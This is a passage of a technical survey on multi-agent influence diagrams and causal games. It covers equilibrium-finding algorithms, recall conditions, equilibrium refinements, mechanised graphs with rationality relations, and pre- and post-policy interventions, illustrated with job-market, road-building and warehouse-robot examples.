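3. Hold every rule outside the component fixed, which turns those decisions into chance variables. Convert the small game that is left into a tree and find a Nash equilibrium with a standard solver.
4. Put the new rules into the profile and go on to the next component.

Each step changes only rules that are irrelevant to the components already solved, so the earlier solutions stay optimal. This holds even when several rules change, because Koller and Milch prove that rules that are irrelevant separately are also irrelevant in combination. They also assume that agents never forget what they did or knew, which rules out cases where an agent could gain by changing its rules at several decisions at once but not by changing any one of them.

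They tried the algorithm on the road example, with plots on both sides of the road, three types of land and three types of building. A landowner needs to know the rules of two neighbours: the one across the road, who builds at the same time, and the one to the south, who builds later. The rules of the neighbours to the north are irrelevant, because the landowner can see what they built. Each component is therefore a pair of facing plots, and the algorithm solves for two landowners at a time, starting at the southern end of the road and working north.

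With four landowners, the game tree has 6,561 leaves, but standard solvers use a table with an entry for every combination of pure policies. Each of the two southern landowners has 27 decision contexts and so 3²⁷ pure policies, and each of the two northern ones has 3³. The table therefore has 3⁶⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10²⁸. (Koller and Milch print 4.7 × 10²⁷, which doesn't match their formula.) With 34 landowners, the tree alone has 3⁶⁸ leaves. Koller and Milch's algorithm split this game into seventeen small games and solved it in about an hour and 21 minutes. Its running time grew only polynomially with the number of landowners.

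### Information an agent can ignore

Splitting up a game doesn't help much if one decision is too big to solve. The number of decision contexts grows exponentially with the number of observations. If every landowner could see all the plots to the north, a landowner in the tenth row would observe 18 buildings and the type of their own land. That gives 3¹⁹ contexts, or more than a billion.

Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, identify observations that an agent can ignore. A set of observations is ignorable at a decision if the agent has an optimal rule that doesn't use them, whatever the numbers in the game and whatever rules apply at the other decisions. The observations are ignorable if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate them from the payoffs that the decision can affect. Deleting observation arrows is safe if every equilibrium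 of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original.

Deleting ignorable arrows one decision at a time is safe, but it can miss arrows that we could delete together. In one example, a film star and a robot each choose one of two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, although neither cares about signs. Neither can ignore the sign as long as the other might act on it. But if both ignore it, neither can gain by starting to pay attention to it.

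Milch and Koller's second algorithm therefore deletes every observation arrow first, then repeatedly restores those that would be useful to an agent in the reduced game, until there are none left to restore. It never restores the observation of the sign. In the larger road game, each landowner regains at most three observations: the type of their own land and the two buildings immediately to the north. This reduces the number of contexts to 27. The one-at-a-time method deletes nothing in that game, because each landowner has to predict a neighbour who sees the same buildings.

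The equilibria that remain may be worse for the agents. In another version of the story, the star no longer minds the robot and only wants the best food. Only the robot knows which restaurant is better, but it only wants to eat with the star, who sees where the robot goes before choosing. In the equilibrium that suits both best, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. But the star would follow the robot anywhere, so the robot gains nothing from knowing which restaurant is better, and that knowledge is ignorable under the test. Once we delete the arrow representing that knowledge, the robot's choice carries no information about the food, and the star finds the better restaurant only by luck. Both algorithms lose the good equilibrium in this way, so using them to speed up a calculation preserves some equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

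### What agents have to remember

An agent has perfect recall if it satisfies the "no forgetting" assumption of single-agent influence diagrams. Perfect recall matters because agents can randomise in two ways. So far we have assumed that an agent uses a behavioural policy, which means it randomises separately at each decision. An agent with a mixed policy instead picks a complete plan at random before the game starts and sticks to it.

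John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may use mixed policies. An agent with perfect recall can replace any mixed policy with a behavioural policy without changing the probability of any outcome, so every finite game in which all agents have perfect recall also has an equilibrium in behavioural policies.

Sufficient recall is enough for that last result. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph has no cycles among the agent's own decisions. Perfect recall implies this, but an agent can have sufficient recall and still forget things. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and answers yes or no. Later it remembers its answer but not how the coin landed, and answers yes or no again. If its payoff depends only on the two answers, it has sufficient recall, because the best second answer doesn't depend on the rule it used to choose the first.

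This agent still cannot match some mixed policies with a behavioural one. Suppose it picks one of two plans with equal probability. Under the first, it says yes after heads and no after tails, then repeats its answer. Under the second, it always says yes and then no. The agent therefore says yes twice only after heads, although its first answer is sometimes yes after tails too. If it randomised afresh at the second answer, it couldn't tell whether that first yes followed heads or tails, so it would sometimes say yes twice after tails. The game still has a behavioural equilibrium, as every game with sufficient recall does.

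Without sufficient recall, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Hammond and colleagues adapt an example in which agent one answers yes or no twice, each time without knowing its other answer, and agent two answers once without seeing anything. With simple payoffs, if agent one's answers differ, it gets −2 and agent two gets 0. If they agree, agent one gets 1 if agent two gives the same answer and −1 if it does not, and agent two gets the negative of agent one's payoff.

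Agent two can't be certain of its answer in equilibrium, because agent one would then give that answer twice and agent two would want to switch. Agent two must therefore be indifferent, so two yeses from agent one have to be exactly as likely as two noes. If agent one says yes with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second, this means

$$pq=(1-p)(1-q),\quad\text{so}\quad q=1-p$$

Agent one's answers then differ with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least ½. When the answers agree, its gains and losses cancel out, so its expected payoff is at most −1. But against any policy of agent two, either "always yes" or "always no" would give agent one at least 0, so it would deviate.

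A mixed policy solves the problem. Agent one tosses a fair coin before the game to choose an answer and gives that answer both times, agent two also answers at random, and neither can do better. The single toss makes agent one's answers match, which randomising each answer separately can't guarantee. In the relevance graph, agent one's two decisions form a cycle because each answer should match the other.

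*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) extends the solution methods to forgetful agents and to absent-minded ones, who can't tell whether they have already made the decision they now face. It uses mixed policies and two types of correlated equilibrium, in which a random signal coordinates what the agents do. The absence of a behavioural equilibrium therefore limits only one way of randomising, and we can still analyse the game if we are willing to assume that the agent has some way to coordinate its own choices.

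### Subgames and more demanding equilibria

A Nash equilibrium may include plans that an agent would not want to carry out if the occasion arose. Game theorists deal with this by looking at subgames, parts of a game that we can solve separately. In a game tree, a subgame consists of a node and everything that follows it, provided no information set lies only partly inside it.

Hammond and colleagues define subgames for MAIDs in terms of relevance. A subgame's graph must contain, for each of its decisions, every variable whose rule or table could matter to that decision. The extra-parent test works for chance and payoff variables too. The graph must also contain every variable on a directed path between two of its members. We then fix the values of the variables outside the graph. In the warehouse game, robot two's decision, the breakage and robot two's payoff form such a graph. It gives two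 subgames, one in which robot one moved quickly and one in which it moved slowly.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that the agents could reach under some profile. If all agents have sufficient recall, at least one exists in behavioural policies, and we can find one by solving the smallest subgames first. Without sufficient recall, there may be none, even if we allow mixed policies. Under a mixed policy, an agent draws a whole plan at random. The draw is a hidden common cause of all the agent's decisions, so it may connect decisions that looked irrelevant to each other in the graph.

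The warehouse game has three equilibria in pure policies.

| Robot one | Robot two | Payoffs | Subgame perfect? | Trembling-hand perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | always patrols | 2, 5 | no | no |
| slow | patrols only if robot one is quick | 2, 6 | yes | no |
| quick | patrols only if robot one is quick | 2, 5 | yes | yes |

If robot two always patrols, robot one gets 2 by moving quickly and 1 by moving slowly, so it moves quickly. Robot two then gets 5 by patrolling and 4 by staying put, so it patrols. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if robot one did move slowly, nothing would break, and robot two would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by staying put. Always patrolling is not optimal in that subgame, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

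Both remaining equilibria have robot two patrol only when robot one is quick. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out either equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfection rules one out by allowing for occasional mistakes by the agents. We require every action to have at least some small probability, find an equilibrium of this changed game, and let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. A profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is a limit of equilibria found this way.

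Suppose robot two fails to patrol with probability $\varepsilon$ when robot one is quick, and patrols by mistake with probability $\varepsilon'$ when it is slow. Robot one's expected payoffs are

$$\text{quick: } 2(1-\varepsilon)+4\varepsilon=2+2\varepsilon,\qquad \text{slow: } 2(1-\varepsilon')+1\cdot\varepsilon'=2-\varepsilon'$$

Both kinds of mistake, however rare, make moving quickly the better choice, so the equilibrium in which robot one moves slowly is ruled out. (The game also has equilibria in which a robot randomises, and the same two steps remove them.) Moving slowly is weakly dominated, meaning that another policy never does worse and sometimes does better. In games with two agents, trembling-hand perfection always excludes such policies. The remaining equilibrium isn't the best one for the robots as a group, because robot two would get 6 if robot one moved slowly, and robot one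 would lose nothing.

Neither refinement narrows down the equilibria of the job-market game. The two decisions are relevant to each other, so the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Trembles don't exclude any equilibria either, because the definition lets us choose which mistakes are more common. Take the equilibria in which nobody goes to university, and suppose lazy workers enrol by mistake twice as often as hard-working ones. A graduate is then hard-working with probability 1/3, which makes the firm indifferent, so it may hire graduates with any probability $q$. The same argument applies to non-graduates in the equilibria where everybody attends. Excluding the odder values of $q$ would require an assumption about which type of worker is more likely to make the mistake, and neither definition contains one.

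### MAIDs compared with game trees

Hammond and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria are preserved when a game is converted from a tree to a MAID or back. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the MAID, so a subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID is also subgame perfect in the tree. The reverse can fail because the MAID may have subgames that the tree lacks.

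They illustrate this with a version of the job-market game in which the firm cares about the degree itself and not about temperament. Suppose the firm earns 3 from hiring a graduate, loses 2 from hiring a non-graduate and gets 0 from rejecting anyone. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires nobody and the worker never goes to university. This is implausible because the firm would want to hire a graduate if one applied, but subgame perfection in the tree doesn't exclude it. The firm can't see temperament, so each of its information sets spans the hard-working and lazy branches, and the tree has no smaller subgame. In the MAID, temperament no longer affects the firm's payoff, so the worker's rule is irrelevant to the firm. The firm's response to a degree is therefore its own subgame, and in the only equilibrium of that subgame the firm hires the graduate.

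Extra subgames also save time in finding equilibria. Hammond and colleagues measured this with PyCID, their open-source Python library for influence diagrams, which finds equilibria by working through the subgames. In their test, all agents lay down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The first agent gets 1 if everybody shows heads and 0 otherwise. The other agents play in pairs, where one wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Nobody sees anybody else's coin, so the tree has no proper subgames and a solver has to solve the whole game at once. In the MAID, each pair is a subgame with a single equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random. Once the pairs are solved, the first agent's best choice is heads, because it can win only with heads.

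With nine agents, solving the MAID was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree, averaged over seven runs. The test is ideal for the method because the game consists of small independent games and one trivial decision. Where neither representation has proper subgames, Hammond and colleagues expect the times to be comparable. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, which means a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method. A MAID doesn't make that task easier within a component, so it helps only if the components are small.

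Trees are more natural than MAIDs for games in which one move can end play while another leads to many more moves. If two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, for at most twenty turns, the tree has only 21 leaves, one for each turn at which somebody might stop and one for the case in which nobody does. A MAID in which each payoff depends directly on all twenty decisions needs a payoff table with 2²⁰ rows, over a million, nearly all of which include moves after the game has ended. Storing the table as a small tree saves space, but the diagram still doesn't show that the game can stop early. A MAID's graph also can't have cycles, which makes it awkward for games in which decision A sometimes depends on decision B and B sometimes depends on A, as when chance decides who moves first. In a tree, each branch can have its own order.

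## Adding decision rules and parameters to the graph

A plain MAID describes a game but not how the agents choose their decision rules. Suppose half the workers in the job-market game are hard-working. In the equilibria where nobody goes to university, the firm hires every non-graduate. If the share of hard workers fell to a quarter, the firm would do better to reject them all, because making an offer is worthwhile only if the chance of a hard worker is at least 1/3. The firm's hiring rule therefore depends on the share of hard workers, but no arrow in the MAID represents this. An arrow from $T$ to $D^2$ would mean that the firm sees each applicant's temperament, which it can't. The firm is instead responding to the probability table for $T$, which has no node in a MAID.

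Hammond and colleagues' mechanised MAID adds mechanism variables to the diagram, along with arrows between them and a rationality relation for each decision.

### Mechanism variables

Every variable in the original diagram gets one new parent, called a mechanism variable. For a chance or utility variable $V$, this is a parameter variable, $\Theta_V$, whose value is the whole table for $V$. For a decision $D$, it is a decision-rule variable, $\Pi_D$, whose value is a decision rule for $D$. The job-market game has five variables, so it gets five mechanism variables.

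| Mechanism variable | What its value specifies | Value in the job-market game |
|---|---|---|
| $\Theta_T$ | the share of hard workers | ½ |
| $\Theta_{U^1}$ | the worker's payoffs | 5 for an offer, minus 1 or 2 for university |
| $\Theta_{U^2}$ | the firm's payoffs | 3, −2, −1 or 0 |
| $\Pi_{D^1}$ | how often hard and lazy workers go to university ($a$ and $b$) | the worker chooses |
| $\Pi_{D^2}$ | how often the firm hires graduates and non-graduates ($r$ and $s$) | the firm chooses |

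The extra parent in Koller and Milch's test for s-reachability is a decision-rule variable of this kind. Dawid also gave each variable a parent representing its mechanism, but he did not study how the mechanisms depend on one another.

In a mechanised MAID, arrows may run from any mechanism variable into any other decision-rule variable. They never run into a parameter variable, because the game fixes the parameters. We can draw all the permitted arrows first and later delete the unnecessary ones.

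The mechanised MAID makes the same predictions as the plain one under any given policy profile. It also describes which profiles the agents might choose.

### Rationality relations

A rationality relation $r_D$ says which rules an agent may choose at decision $D$, given the values of the mechanism variables with arrows into $\Pi_D$. The usual choice is best response. If agent $i$ makes decision $D$, and $\pi_{-D}$ stands for the rules at all other decisions, then

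$$\pi_D\in r_D^{\mathrm{BR}}(\mathrm{pa}_{\Pi_D})\iff \pi_D\in\arg\max_{\hat\pi_D}\sum_{U\in\mathbf U^i}\mathbb E_{(\hat\pi_D,\,\pi_{-D})}[U]$$

This has to be a relation rather than a function because an agent may have several best rules. For example, when half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go to university, the firm is indifferent about hiring non-graduates, so any probability $s$ of hiring them is a best response. A function would return only one value of $s$, but only $s = 4/5$ gives an equilibrium, and the firm has no reason of its own to prefer that value. The only formal requirement is that the relation be serial, meaning that it allows at least one rule for any values of the other mechanism variables.

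The worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule, and vice versa, so arrows run both ways between $\Pi_{D^1}$ and $\Pi_{D^2}$. The original variables still form an acyclic graph, as the product formula requires. Each relation between the mechanism variables is a condition on the complete set of rules, and we look for sets that meet all the conditions together. The mechanism variables can therefore form a cycle, since their arrows don't represent one event leading to another.

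A policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation is a rational outcome. For example, both relations hold if everybody attends university and the firm hires only graduates. If only hard workers attend and the firm still hires only graduates, the worker's relation fails.

When each agent makes only one decision, its decision rule is its whole policy. The best-response relations are then the condition for a Nash equilibrium, so the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. In the job-market game, these equilibria are the three families we found earlier.

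When an agent makes several decisions, the relations can also allow outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose an agent first decides whether to open a shop and then how to run it. It gets 1 if it keeps the shop closed, 2 if it opens the shop and runs it well, and 0 if it opens the shop and runs it badly. Its policy is to keep the shop closed, and to run it badly if it ever opens. Keeping the shop closed is best given the plan to run it badly, and every plan for running it is equally good given that it stays closed, so both relations hold and the policy is a rational outcome. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the agent could double its payoff by changing both rules together.

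Hammond and colleagues remove this outcome by defining a stricter, subgame-perfect relation, which requires a rule to be a best response in every subgame that contains the decision and that some policy profile could reach. In the subgame where the shop has opened, the agent must run it well, so the agent opens the shop. Fox (2024) proves in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that in games with sufficient recall, the rational outcomes under this relation are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria.

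### Agents who satisfice or make mistakes

Rationality relations can also describe agents who don't always choose a best response. A satisficing agent accepts any rule whose expected payoff is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. In the job-market game, a worker with a tolerance of 1.5 or more could choose "attend if hard-working" when the firm hires only graduates. The firm can then infer temperament from education in a rational outcome, which never happens if both agents respond optimally.

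To model an error-prone agent, we can require its decision rule to give every action some minimum probability, and let the relation allow the best rules that meet this requirement. Different agents can have different relations. Suppose the firm makes no mistakes, but both hard-working and lazy workers take each action at least 10 per cent of the time. Repeating the earlier case analysis with this restriction leaves three rational outcomes.

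| Hard workers who attend | Lazy workers who attend | Chance of an offer with a degree | Chance of an offer without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 10% | 1 | 4/5 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 | 3/5 |

The firm now meets both graduates and non-graduates in every outcome, so it no longer has free choices about applicants it never sees. In the last row, lazy workers attend slightly less often than they could. If they also attended 90 per cent of the time, half of the non-graduates would be hard-working, the firm would hire all of them, and no worker would want to attend.

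A relation need not describe sensible behaviour. Hammond and colleagues mention agents who always act at random and agents who minimise their own expected utility. The framework works for any serial relation, so the analyst has to justify their choice of relation.

### Which arrows the graph needs

Given a set of rationality relations, a mechanism variable $\mathrm M_V$ is relevant to a decision rule $\Pi_D$ if changing $\mathrm M_V$ alone can change the set of rules that $r_D$ allows. An arrow from an irrelevant variable has no effect, so we can delete it. Hammond and colleagues call the graph minimal when only the relevant arrows remain.

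For best responses we can find these arrows from the original diagram. Fox's proof starts by splitting up the part of the agent's expected utility that the decision can affect:

$$\sum_{U\in\mathbf U^i\cap\mathrm{Desc}_D}\;\sum_{\mathrm{pa}_D}P(\mathrm{pa}_D)\sum_{d}\pi_D(d\mid\mathrm{pa}_D)\;\mathbb E[U\mid d,\mathrm{pa}_D]$$

The agent chooses only $\pi_D$. Another mechanism can change which rules are best only through the probability of a decision context, $P(\mathrm{pa}_D)$, or through the expected payoff of an action in that context, $\mathbb E[U\mid d,\mathrm{pa}_D]$. This leads to the graphical criterion. In the graph with no arrows between mechanism variables, $\mathrm M_V$ is relevant to $\Pi_D$ if and only if

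$$\mathrm M_V\not\perp \mathbf U^i\cap\mathrm{Desc}_D\mid D,\mathrm{Pa}_D\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm M_V\not\perp\mathrm{Pa}_D$$

provided that the agent has some payoff variable downstream of $D$. The condition on the left is s-reachability, extended to chance and utility variables. The condition on the right holds whenever $V$ is one of the variables the agent observes, or an ancestor of one. As with s-reachability, "relevant" here means relevant for at least some choice of numbers.

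The job-market game has eight possible arrows between mechanism variables, and the criterion keeps six.

| From | Into | Can it change what an action is worth in a known context? | Can it change how likely the contexts are? | Keep the arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firm's rule | worker's rule | yes, through $D^2$ | no | yes |
| worker's payoffs | worker's rule | yes, directly | no | yes |
| firm's payoffs | worker's rule | no | no | no |
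| share of hard workers | worker's rule | no, the worker knows $T$ | yes | yes |
| worker's rule | firm's rule | yes, a degree is evidence about $T$ | yes | yes |
| firm's payoffs | firm's rule | yes, directly | no | yes |
| worker's payoffs | firm's rule | no | no | no |
| share of hard workers | firm's rule | yes, through $T$ | yes | yes |

Each agent needs to know what the other will do, but not why, so it can ignore the other's payoffs. The firm's payoffs can still affect the worker indirectly. If the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker rose from 2 to 5, the firm would make offers only when the chance of a hard worker was at least 5/9. It would then reject non-graduates if nobody attended university, so the worker could no longer count on a job without a degree. In the graph, this effect follows the route $\Theta_{U^2}\to\Pi_{D^2}\to\Pi_{D^1}$.

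The worker's rule depends on the share of hard workers, even though the worker knows its own temperament. Suppose the firm hires only graduates. Hard and lazy workers both do better with a degree, so if half of all workers are lazy, the only best rule is for everybody to attend. If there are no lazy workers, "attend if hard-working" is just as good, because the part of the rule for lazy workers never applies. Raising the share of hard workers from ½ to 1 therefore changes the set of best rules, which makes the share relevant. Only changes to this set matter for an optimising worker, so a rise from ½ to 0.9 makes no difference.

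The arrow disappears if we require a rule to be optimal in each decision context, however unlikely. The rule must then prescribe a good choice for a lazy worker even if no workers are lazy. How common lazy workers are no longer matters, so s-reachability is the only remaining test. Hammond and colleagues link s-reachability to subgame perfection, which also requires good choices in situations that never arise. But the match isn't exact. The job-market game has no proper subgames, so their subgame-perfect relation, taken literally, allows the same rules as plain best response.

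For a satisficing worker, smaller changes in the share matter too. If the firm hires only graduates, a lazy worker who doesn't attend gets 3 less than one who does, so "attend if hard-working" falls short of the best rule by 3 times the share of lazy workers. The shortfall is 1.5 when half are lazy and 0.3 when a tenth are, so a worker with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept the rule only in the second case.

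Hammond and colleagues give a method for finding similar criteria for other relations. We first find the shortest list of probabilities that determines which rules the relation allows. A standard d-separation test then shows whether changing a variable's table could change any probability on the list. For an agent who always acts at random, the list is empty, so the agent's decision-rule variable needs no incoming arrows.

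### Mechanisms that depend on one another

Causal modellers usually assume that the mechanisms in a system are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others and learning about one gives no information about the others. For example, replacing a fuel gauge with a less accurate one doesn't affect how the tank fills. Strategic agents break this assumption. When the share of hard workers falls to a quarter, the firm changes its table for job offers even though nobody has interfered with the firm.

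This can mislead anyone who combines data from several games. Suppose an economist pools hiring records from many towns, each with its own share of hard workers. Within one town, once we know an applicant's education, their temperament doesn't help us predict whether the firm made an offer, because the firm saw only education. In the pooled records, temperament may help predict offers among non-graduates. Firms in towns with many hard workers hire non-graduates and firms elsewhere reject them, so a hard-working non-graduate is more likely to live where firms make offers. The mechanised graph shows this connection as the path $T\leftarrow\Theta_T\to\Pi_{D^2}\to D^2$. The independences in a plain MAID hold only when the mechanism variables stay fixed.

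### What the model assumes

Hammond and colleagues keep the usual assumption that all agents know the game's parameters. This is a strong assumption about a real labour market, and relaxing it requires a model in which agents can hold different beliefs about the game.

The best-response relation also takes the other agents' rules as given. It specifies what the worker would do in response to the firm's rule, but not how the worker comes to know or expect that rule. If the agents have never met and have no history to learn from, they may fail to reach any of the rational outcomes.

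When there are many rational outcomes, the model doesn't determine which one occurs. It therefore gives a set of values for the worker's expected payoff, for instance, unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as a probability for each outcome.

A game may also have no rational outcome, even though each relation always allows some rule. Suppose two agents each put down a coin, and neither may randomise. One wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Whichever way the coins lie, one agent would rather turn its coin over.

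If the agents may randomise, the best-response relations always have at least one rational outcome in a finite game. This follows from Nash's theorem if we treat each decision as made by a separate player. It holds even in the earlier game where a forgetful agent answers yes or no twice and no Nash equilibrium exists in behavioural policies. If all three answers in that game are random, with equal chances of yes and no, the forgetful agent gets −1. It can't improve by changing its rule for one answer, although it could get 0 by always saying yes. The game has a rational outcome only because the relations are defined by changes to one rule at a time.

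### Related models of causes and choices

White and Chalak's settable systems also represent optimisation and equilibrium in a causal model. As Hammond and colleagues describe them, they handle cycles by splitting a variable into a response, the output of its own equation, and a setting, an input to other equations. They also specify the algorithm agents use to choose and the procedure for selecting one equilibrium from many. A settable system for the job-market game would have to specify, for example, how the firm decides about applicants it never meets. It would then give one answer where the mechanised MAID gives several. The single answer is useful if we know how the agents learn or search, but otherwise it depends on a guess about how they do.

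Cyclic causal models use equations for variables that influence one another in a loop, and a solution is a probability distribution that satisfies all the equations. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) covers systems that change over time until they settle. At rest, every rate of change is zero, which gives one equation for each variable, and a stability assumption ensures that the equations have exactly one solution. To fix a variable from outside, we replace its equation with one that sets it to the chosen value. A mechanised MAID uses relations instead of equations, without a stability assumption, so it can have many solutions or none.

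*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses Newcomb's problem to show that mechanised graphs can also distinguish between theories of rational choice. An agent can take a closed box alone or with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the graph, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. It recommends taking one box, which is worth $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, which cuts its link to the rule, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000 and the theory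 recommends it. Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule, which also changes the prediction, and recommends one box. If the closed box is made of glass and the agent can see the million, evidential decision theory also recommends both boxes, because the action no longer provides evidence about the contents. Functional decision theory still recommends one, regardless of what the agent sees. It also assumes that an exact copy of the agent must follow the same rule, so intervening on the rule changes what the copy does. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of such an intervention from observation and experiment.

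## Predictions and interventions, before and after agents choose

Suppose a government secretly sends a worker to university in an equilibrium where nobody goes. The firm has never met a graduate, so the worker's prospects depend on a hiring rule the firm has never used. If the government announces its plan in advance, the firm will work out a new rule first. A mechanised MAID can represent both cases, provided its arrows stand for causes.

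### Causal games

Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents choose. Once we specify those rules, we can compute the effect of $do(X=x)$ as in any causal Bayesian network.

A plain MAID doesn't have to meet this condition. In the fuel gauge example, the arrow between tank and gauge could point either way and still fit the same observations. If a pilot reads the gauge and decides whether to take off, both diagrams give the same best decision rule, but only one correctly predicts the effect of forcing the needle. We can therefore find a game's equilibria without knowing the direction of causation, but we need to know it to predict the effects of interventions.

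### One answer for each rational outcome

A Bayesian network gives one answer to a question about a probability. A game gives one for each rational outcome, and Hammond and colleagues define the answer as the whole set. If we observe $z$ and want the probability of $x$, the answer is

$$\{P^{\pi}(x\mid z)\;:\;\pi \text{ is a rational outcome and } P^{\pi}(z)>0\}$$

The second condition removes the outcomes in which we could never have observed $z$.

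Suppose we learn that a worker in the job-market game went to university, and we want the worker's expected payoff. As before, half of all workers are hard-working and both agents choose best responses. This observation rules out the equilibria in which nobody attends. If half of the hard workers and no lazy ones attend, every graduate is hard-working and gets a job, for a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. If everybody attends, every graduate gets a job and the payoff is equally likely to be 5 − 1 = 4 or 5 − 2 = 3, so the expected payoff is 7/2. The answer is the set {7/2, 4}.

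We can also observe a decision rule instead of an action. If we learn that the worker's rule is to attend whatever their temperament, only the equilibria in which everybody attends remain, and the answer is 7/2. We learn less from observing a single degree, because it is consistent with two different rules.

We can summarise a set of answers in several ways. We can give bounds, such as that a graduate expects at least 7/2 and at most 4. We can ask whether a claim holds in every rational outcome or in at least one. For instance, the claim that a graduate expects more than 3.6 is true in one kind of equilibrium but not in the other. Or we can give each outcome a probability and average the answers.

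Averaging needs the most care. If we give 7/2 and 4 equal weight, the average is 3.75. But suppose we considered the three families of equilibria equally likely before seeing the degree. In one family every worker has a degree, and in another only a quarter do, so seeing a degree is evidence for the first. The weights become 4/5 and 1/5, and the average is 3.6. The game doesn't determine the initial weights either. It has infinitely many equilibria, so we can't treat them all as equally likely until we decide how to count them.

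### Secret and public interventions

A post-policy intervention changes one of the original variables after the agents have fixed their decision rules. We find the rational outcomes of the original game, then alter the result. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and the agents know about it when they choose. We alter the game first, then find its rational outcomes. In both cases the answer has the form

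$$\{P^{\pi}(x\mid do(I))\;:\;\pi \text{ is a rational outcome of the game after } I\}$$

A post-policy intervention does not change the set of rational outcomes. It differs from a pre-policy intervention in what the agents know, not in the order of moves. An intervention that a government plans years ahead is still post-policy if it is kept secret from the agents.

Suppose the government forces a worker to attend university and the firm doesn't know. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so the expected cost of attending is 3/2. The firm hires graduates with probability $r$, so the worker's expected payoff is $5r-3/2$. In two of the three families of equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, and the worker's expected payoff is 7/2.

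In the equilibria where nobody chooses to attend, $r$ can take any value from 0 to 1, so the worker can get anything from −3/2, with a degree and no job, to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only the two endpoints in both the preprint and the published article, but all the values in between are also answers.

Forcing a worker to get a degree leads to a different prediction than observing that the worker has one. If half of the hard workers attend by choice, a worker who is observed to have a degree expects 4, because the degree shows that the worker is hard-working. A worker who is forced to get one expects 7/2, because a forced degree is not evidence of temperament.

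Next, suppose the government announces a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability ½. Graduates and non-graduates are now equally likely to be hard-working, so the firm hires everybody. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − ½ × 3/2 = 17/4. No equilibrium of the original game contains this lottery rule, so a query conditioned on *observing* the worker follow it returns the empty set.

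If the government hides the same lottery from the firm, the firm keeps its old rule. The worker then gets $5(r+s)/2-3/4$, where $s$ is the probability that the firm hires a non-graduate. In the second equilibrium, where $r=1$ and $s=4/5$, the worker gets 15/4.

| Worker's expected payoff | Nobody attends | Half of hard workers attend | Everybody attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 4 | 7/2 |
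| Secretly forced to attend | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Secret lottery | 7/4 to 17/4 | 15/4 | 7/4 to 13/4 |

The columns show which equilibrium the agents were in before the government intervened. Because the agents keep their rules, we can compare the rows within each column. Secretly forcing the worker to attend does not help the worker in any equilibrium.

We can't make the same comparison for a public intervention, because the agents may move to a different equilibrium. The public lottery gives the worker 17/4. That is 3/4 less than before if nobody used to attend, 1/4 more if half of the hard workers did, and 3/4 more if everybody did. We can't say whether the lottery helps the worker unless we know which equilibrium the agents were playing before.

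Interventions on chance variables also depend on what the agents know. Suppose the share of hard workers falls from a half to a quarter. If neither agent knows about the general fall, they keep their rules and the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 13/4, depending on the equilibrium. If both know, repeating the earlier case analysis gives two kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody attends, the firm rejects non-graduates, and it would hire a graduate with probability at most 1/5. The worker gets 0.
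- All hard workers and two thirds of lazy ones attend. The firm hires graduates with probability 2/5 and rejects non-graduates. The worker gets 1/4 on average.

Almost all of the worker's loss comes from the firm's response to the fall in the share of hard workers, rather than from the fall itself.

### Interventions that only some agents know about

An intervention may be public to one agent and secret from another. A worker may have a job offer elsewhere that the firm hasn't heard about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker hasn't heard about. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They build every intervention from four primitive operations:

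1. Give an original variable a new table, possibly with different parents. Fixing its value is a special case.
2. Change a mechanism variable, by fixing it or by giving a decision a new rationality relation.
3. Add a new variable.
4. Remove a variable.

They prove that this list of primitive operations is sound and complete. They define an intervention as a change that turns the set of probability distributions for the old game's rational outcomes into the corresponding set for a new game. Soundness means that every primitive operation is an intervention, and completeness means that primitive operations can produce any intervention. To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one and attach the new rationality relations. This replaces the whole game, so the theorem doesn't help a designer find a small or practical intervention.

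Mishra and colleagues handle partial knowledge by applying the operations in stages. At each stage, they solve the current game and fix the decision rules of the agents who won't learn of any later changes. If the worker and the firm each know something the other doesn't, the procedure undoes one set of changes before applying the other. It picks one rational outcome at random at each stage, so a single run gives only one member of the answer set.

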